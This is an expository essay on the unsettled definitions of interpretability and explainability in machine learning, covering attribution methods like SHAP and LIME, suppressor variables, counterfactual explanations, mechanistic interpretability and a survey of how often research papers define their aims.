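Researchers disagree about which work belongs to explainability partly because they have never agreed on what it means to explain a network. Lipton observed in 2016 that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had managed to write down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about interpretable models only looked scientific. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined.

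Interpretability is poorly defined partly because papers commonly use the term in two conflicting ways. Some call a model interpretable if people can follow how it works, while others require only that it give reasons for its outputs afterwards. Doctors meet only the second requirement, so someone who wants networks to be as interpretable as people may be asking only for reasons after the fact, or for something that no person provides.

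### Interpretability and explainability

Several authors have tried to tidy up the language by giving "interpretability" and "explainability" separate meanings, but they draw the line in different places.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive feature of a model, meaning how much sense the model makes to an observer. They treat explainability as active, covering anything the model does to clarify its workings. Post-hoc methods can therefore make an uninterpretable model explainable. But their glossary blurs this distinction by defining interpretability as "the ability to explain", which sounds active. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly reserve "interpretable" for models designed to be simple enough to read and "explainability" for post-hoc methods.

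Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define the two terms quite differently. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure and requires that scientists can see, at least roughly, how the model's outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. Explainability concerns scientific content and requires scientists to connect what they have seen with existing knowledge of their field. Because scientists must interpret a model before they can make this connection, Gambhir and colleagues conclude that a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, however, post-hoc methods produce exactly this kind of model, one that is explainable but not interpretable.

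Suppose astronomers train a network to classify galaxies and compute gradient maps for it, but cannot relate the highlighted regions to any known physics. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would probably call this network explainable but not interpretable, while Gambhir and colleagues would call it somewhat interpretable but not explainable.

The physicists' claim is also hard to test, because they count even a partial understanding of a model as interpretability. They list AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable. But they explain in a footnote that its design uses the biological fact that parts of a protein lying close together have related histories of mutation. If that knowledge counts as partial understanding, AlphaFold is partly interpretable and partly explainable.

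Gambhir and colleagues believe that their definitions match common usage in AI. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, most of them in industry. Ten associated interpretability with a model's inner workings, which fits the physicists' definition fairly well. But ten associated explainability with a model's output, which does not fit their definition of that word. Seven considered the words interchangeable, so at least two of them must also have associated explainability with a model's output. Usage varied more among the academic researchers than among the practitioners. The sample is small, but all 15 people had at least two years of experience, so the disagreement isn't just confusion among beginners.

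Different vocabularies do little harm if every paper defines its terms, but they can do more harm in contracts and regulations. A hospital that orders an "explainable" network might receive a short list of rules or a deep network with heatmaps, and the supplier could argue that either met the order.

### Circular definitions

The 2020 version of the field guide by Ras and colleagues starts from a network's properties, but its test is circular. A network "promotes explainability" if it shows a trait related to explainability, so readers must already know what explainability is to apply the test.

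The guide names four traits: confidence, trust, safety and ethics. Replacing the circular phrase in the definition with this list would remove the circularity but make the definition far too broad, because a network would promote explainability if it had any one of the four. The guide treats accuracy on test data as a measure of trust, so a network with perfect accuracy would promote explainability even if nobody knew how it worked.

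In the 2021 version, Ras and colleagues leave the definition of explanation to philosophers and accept as an explanation any information that helps a user understand the model. They add that a useful explanation must be satisfactory, which depends on the user, the task and the conditions of use, so engineers must design explanations case by case. They also acknowledge that the field lacks a general theory. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from a dictionary definition and reached a similar one, in which an explainable AI gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. Both definitions depend on the word "understand", and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that understanding is hard to measure objectively.

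Explanation methods can be circular too. Haufe and colleagues point out that the paper that introduced LIME never defined which features it should highlight. The important features are the ones that LIME highlights, so nobody can show that it has highlighted the wrong ones. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) note in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that LIME and similar methods replace a complex model with a simple one, such as a linear model or a decision tree, and that researchers generally assume the simple one is explainable.

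### What makes an input important

Attribution methods score inputs by their importance, but this word can mean several things. Suppressor variables, the inputs that only cancel noise, show this. A badly adjusted scale has the same structure as the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues. Let $y$ be the true weight of a bag, $x_2$ the amount by which the scale reads too low, and $x_1$ the weight it displays:

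$$x_1 = y - x_2$$

A model can recover a bag's true weight by adding the displayed weight, $x_1$, to the amount by which the scale reads too low, $x_2$. If the bag weighs 1 kg and the scale reads 3 kg too low, the display shows −2 kg and the model outputs −2 + 3 = 1 kg. Both inputs have a coefficient of 1, so they are equally important when measured by the gradient. But the scale's error alone gives no information about the bag's weight.

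How much the scale's error contributes to the model depends on whether the model already has the display. Suppose that bags vary in weight with a standard deviation of 1 kg and that errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 kg. With the display alone, the best linear model accounts for 10% of the variation in weight, because 1 / (1² + 3²) = 0.1. With the error alone it accounts for none, and with both inputs it accounts for all of it. Adding the error first therefore gains nothing, while adding it after the display gains 90 percentage points. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, average over both orders, which gives the error 45% of the credit and the display 55%.

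It is also unclear what it means to change an input. Suppose the bag's weight stays the same. If an engineer enters 4 instead of 3 for the error and leaves the display at −2, the output rises to 2. If someone instead turns the scale's dial until the scale actually reads 4 kg too low, the display falls to −3 and the output is still 1.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum condition that a method must meet to serve the purposes for which people usually want attributions, such as checking a model or making scientific discoveries. If the score $e_j$ marks input $x_j$ as important, then the input must be statistically related to the target:

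$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all violate this condition. Readable models don't solve the problem either, if people take a large weight as a sign of importance. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, $x_1$ is the target plus noise, and $x_2$ is only noise, but the two noises are correlated. If the noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear model have the ratio

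$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $s_1 = 4$, $s_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the ratio is −2. The input that is unrelated to the target then has twice as much weight as the informative one, with the opposite sign. Anyone can read these two weights, but interpreting them correctly requires knowing how the data were generated.

But the proposed condition is too strict for some purposes. If the target is whether two tossed coins match, neither coin is related to the target by itself, so a method that met the condition would have to treat both as unimportant, even though together they determine the target. Haufe and colleagues mention the hope that a network might reveal an unknown interaction between genes, but a method that met the condition could miss such an interaction for the same reason. People who want to know which of their data a bank used would also want to know about suppressors.

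Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different information. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses. A regulator needs to know whether a protected attribute such as race unduly affects decisions, but a model may use that attribute only to remove irrelevant variation from another input. They conclude that no single explanation can meet all these needs.

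"Complete" is similarly ambiguous. Mathematicians call an attribution complete if its scores add up to the right total, while Moshkovitz and colleagues call an explanation complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour for its purpose. The scores in a heatmap of a breast scan could add up to the right total but mark only a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without indicating risk factors or what to do next.

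### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, think that this confusion affects most of the field. An average summarises thousands of incomes in one number, and they argue that post-hoc explanations summarise functions in much the same way. In their definition, a statistic of a function has the form

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

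An explanation method can be defined as a function that takes a network $f$, a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a particular input $x$, and returns a list of $k$ numbers. SHAP and LIME fit this definition, but so do error rates and measures of fairness.

People can use such numbers properly only if they know what the numbers measure. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an *interpretation* if it is clearly connected to an intuitive idea that it captures. An error rate has one, because it measures how likely the model is to get a new case wrong. Counterfactual explanations also have one, because they describe what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Bordt and colleagues argue that many other explanations, including attributions, have no interpretation.

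Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive idea, but philosophers have found ways to argue that it does. One is to show that independent attempts to define the idea lead to the same result. In the 1930s, for example, mathematicians defined computable functions in several very different ways, and all the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Attribution methods, by contrast, often disagree about the same prediction.

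Another way to choose a measure is to list conditions that any good measure has to meet and prove that only one meets them. Supporters of SHAP can argue this way because only Shapley values divide a total in a way that satisfies a certain short list of conditions. But these are conditions for a fair division, which may not answer the user's question, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows.

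Disagreement between explanation methods proves less than Bordt and colleagues suggest. Two methods that disagree cannot both measure the same thing, but each may still measure something definite. The plain gradient, for example, measures how a tiny change in one input affects the output. The problem is often that the paper introducing a method never states what question the method is meant to answer, which Bordt and colleagues also criticize.

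People can misunderstand a statistic even when it has a clear interpretation. A *p*-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, but scientists often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. Bordt and colleagues therefore expect explanations, except counterfactuals, to help mainly people trained in data science. They also doubt that any single statistic can measure a concept as broad as trust.

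They also argue that benchmarks cannot supply an interpretation that an explanation lacks. They compare this to testing whether the average or the median describes incomes better, which would be absurd because the answer depends on what one wants to know. The analogy is a good argument against benchmarks that rank explanations by a general score. It is weaker against experiments in which people use explanations for a particular task, because the task determines what counts as better.

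### How often papers define their aims

The survey of 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, provides figures on the state of the field. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. These are some of the results:

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
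| Show a practical effect, such as finding faults in a model | 76% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Concentrate on mathematical theory | 20% |
| Propose a new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| Include a study with users | 11% |
| Formally define interpretability or explainability | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues say the theoretical papers mostly dealt with side issues. They found similar patterns at conferences on computer vision and language, where formal definitions were even rarer (0% and about 4%, respectively). They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

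The figures record what papers claim, so a paper counted as testing faithfulness may test it badly. The figures may also be inaccurate. The 88% agreement between Gemini and the researchers comes from only 25 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If Gemini got 12% of the answers to every question wrong, the error would be about as large as the 11% of papers recorded as having a formal definition, and the true share could be much lower or higher. The finding that most papers propose new methods is much more reliable.

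Gemini was asked whether each paper claimed to define interpretability or explainability mathematically. With this wording, a paper that defined precisely what a counterfactual has to achieve, but did not define explainability in general, might count as having no definition. The study may therefore underestimate how often researchers define narrower aims, as Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to.

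The study's sample depends on the undefined term, because the researchers could identify papers on explainability only by whether they were presented as being about it. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a blog post by one of the study's authors, describes this as another problem with the terminology.

The same study surveyed 34 people, 71% of them from universities. About 24% did not know which method to choose, and 26% found it unclear how to set the method's parameters. Still, 44% said the explanations helped significantly, and 32% said they helped moderately.

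This looks more favourable than the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, in which 11 of 15 people said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The results are compatible because a method can help without being sufficient. Both groups were small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

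### Proposed solutions

#### Defining explanations by audience, language and purpose

Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in a certain language, for a certain audience and purpose. They call a model explainable if it has an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that achieves its purpose. This definition is more demanding than the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which mentions the audience but not accuracy.

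Merry and colleagues also propose a test. Someone divides the model into parts, states a hypothesis about what each part does, and gives evidence for it. They then do the same for how the parts combine, until they have explained the whole model. The boiler alarm from earlier sections passes easily. One neuron calculates how far the first reading exceeds the second, and the other calculates the reverse. Only one of them can be above zero at a time, so their sum is the size of the difference. Correct descriptions of the two neurons would not explain the alarm without this last step.

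A customer can read a hypothesis in plain words while an expert checks the mathematical evidence for it. This would suit credit decisions, where applicants and regulators have different needs.

By this standard, attribution scores alone can only be evidence for an explanation, because they don't describe what any part of the model does. Merry and colleagues also distinguish a model that is *explainable* from one that someone has *explained*. Large language models are still far from explained, because researchers can describe many of their neurons but know much less about how the neurons work together. Whether these models are explainable remains open, because the test can prove that a model is explainable but not that it isn't.

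Merry and colleagues' definition is weakest on evidence, because it accepts any method of checking a hypothesis that the intended audience considers adequate. An audience that trusts any neat heatmap would be easy to satisfy. The definition also requires accuracy, but someone has to judge that too, using a method the same audience accepts. Almost any model is explainable to some audience for some modest purpose, so calling a model explainable tells readers little unless one names the audience and the purpose.

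#### A narrow definition for mechanistic work

Mechanistic interpretability has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it strictly, requiring the steps of a faithful explanation to match the network's own steps at each layer. This standard doesn't depend on what an audience accepts.

But a printout of every multiplication in the network would match every layer perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add that explanations compress what they describe in a way that helps people understand it, unlike a zip file, which compresses data without making it clearer. This means the definition still depends on what people can understand.

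Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, writing that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee may need a much more precise one. They quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Methods such as sparse autoencoders also introduce assumptions.

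The definition also covers only the network, not the larger system around it. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, but other software picks the token and may run searches or call other models. A perfect explanation of one network might not account for the behaviour of a team of AI agents. The definition is useful for deciding whether research is mechanistic, but people who want to understand a refused loan or an agent's mistake usually need a different kind of explanation.

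#### A separate definition for each task

Moshkovitz and colleagues regard counterfactual explanations as a good example of a well-defined task. In a simple version, the counterfactual for an input $x$ is the closest input with a different output:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z\,:\,f(z)\neq f(x)} \lVert z - x \rVert_1$$

where the distance is the sum of the changes in all the features. Anyone can check whether a proposed counterfactual changes the output, and can refute it by finding a closer one.

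Even this definition leaves open how to measure distance, and the choice of units can change which explanation an applicant gets. Suppose a bank would have approved a refused applicant with either €400 more in monthly income or one fewer missed payment. If distance is measured in euros and number of payments, these changes have sizes of 400 and 1, so one fewer missed payment is the closest counterfactual. If income is measured in thousands of euros instead, the income change has a size of 0.4, so the higher income is closest. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise similar choices in other methods, such as the size of the neighbourhood in LIME and the degree of sparsity in a sparse autoencoder, because nobody has specified what these settings mean for the explanation.

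A counterfactual also shows only what change to the input would change the model's output. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour might change a model's prediction, but the patient would still have the condition.

An exact definition can also reveal that a task is impossible with the available information. Haufe and colleagues describe how Karimi and colleagues defined recourse as the smallest set of real actions that would change a model's decision. They then proved that finding this set generally requires perfect knowledge of how the features cause one another. Observational data alone cannot provide this knowledge, so Karimi and colleagues developed methods that work with partial knowledge. They could hardly have proved this requirement for a vaguer aim, such as giving helpful advice.

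Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know and turn it into a formal problem before designing any explanation method. Researchers would then test the method with mathematical analysis and with artificial data for which they know the right answer. An existing method called Pattern relates each input of a linear model separately to the model's output. In the scale example, it correctly gives the error a score of zero, because the error is unrelated to the true weight that the model calculates. Its scores show which inputs are related to the target, but a developer who deleted every input with a score of zero would ruin the model.

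Researchers can prove that a method solves a formal problem, but not that the problem is the one users had in mind. Haufe and colleagues admit this and recommend that experts from several disciplines agree on each definition with the people who will use the explanations.

Separate definitions do not combine into a general one. For example, they provide no common scale for comparing a counterfactual with a heatmap. This would not be a problem for Bordt and colleagues, who recommend asking which specific questions a method can answer instead of whether its output is an explanation. But Moshkovitz and colleagues call a general definition the "holy grail" of the field.

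#### Letting definitions follow from methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should keep inventing methods and let the definitions emerge later. Deep learning developed this way, as engineers found networks that worked long before theorists could say why. But it had a clear measure of success, which was prediction error on benchmarks that everyone used. Explainability has no such measure, so they expect new methods to add to the confusion. Srinivas finds it hard to say whether the field has made meaningful progress.

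The ability to explain is probably poorly defined in the field as a whole, but some tasks have clear measures. Heatmaps helped factory workers find more defects, and language models' explanations of their answers helped other models predict the explaining models' behaviour. The researchers didn't need a general definition of explanation because they could count correct answers on these tasks.

Srinivas hopes that explainability will find its own equivalent of ImageNet, which became the standard test in computer vision. Researchers agreed that getting better at labelling ImageNet's photographs was progress, even though the test didn't define what it means to see. Explainability researchers could likewise agree on tasks such as finding a planted fault or predicting a model's next answer.

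Many existing measures score explanations by properties such as stability or sparsity rather than by tasks of this kind, and those properties may or may not matter to anyone who uses an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating the usefulness of each property as a hypothesis. Researchers would first test whether more stable explanations, for example, help people do a particular job better, and only then use stability as a cheaper substitute for testing people on that job.
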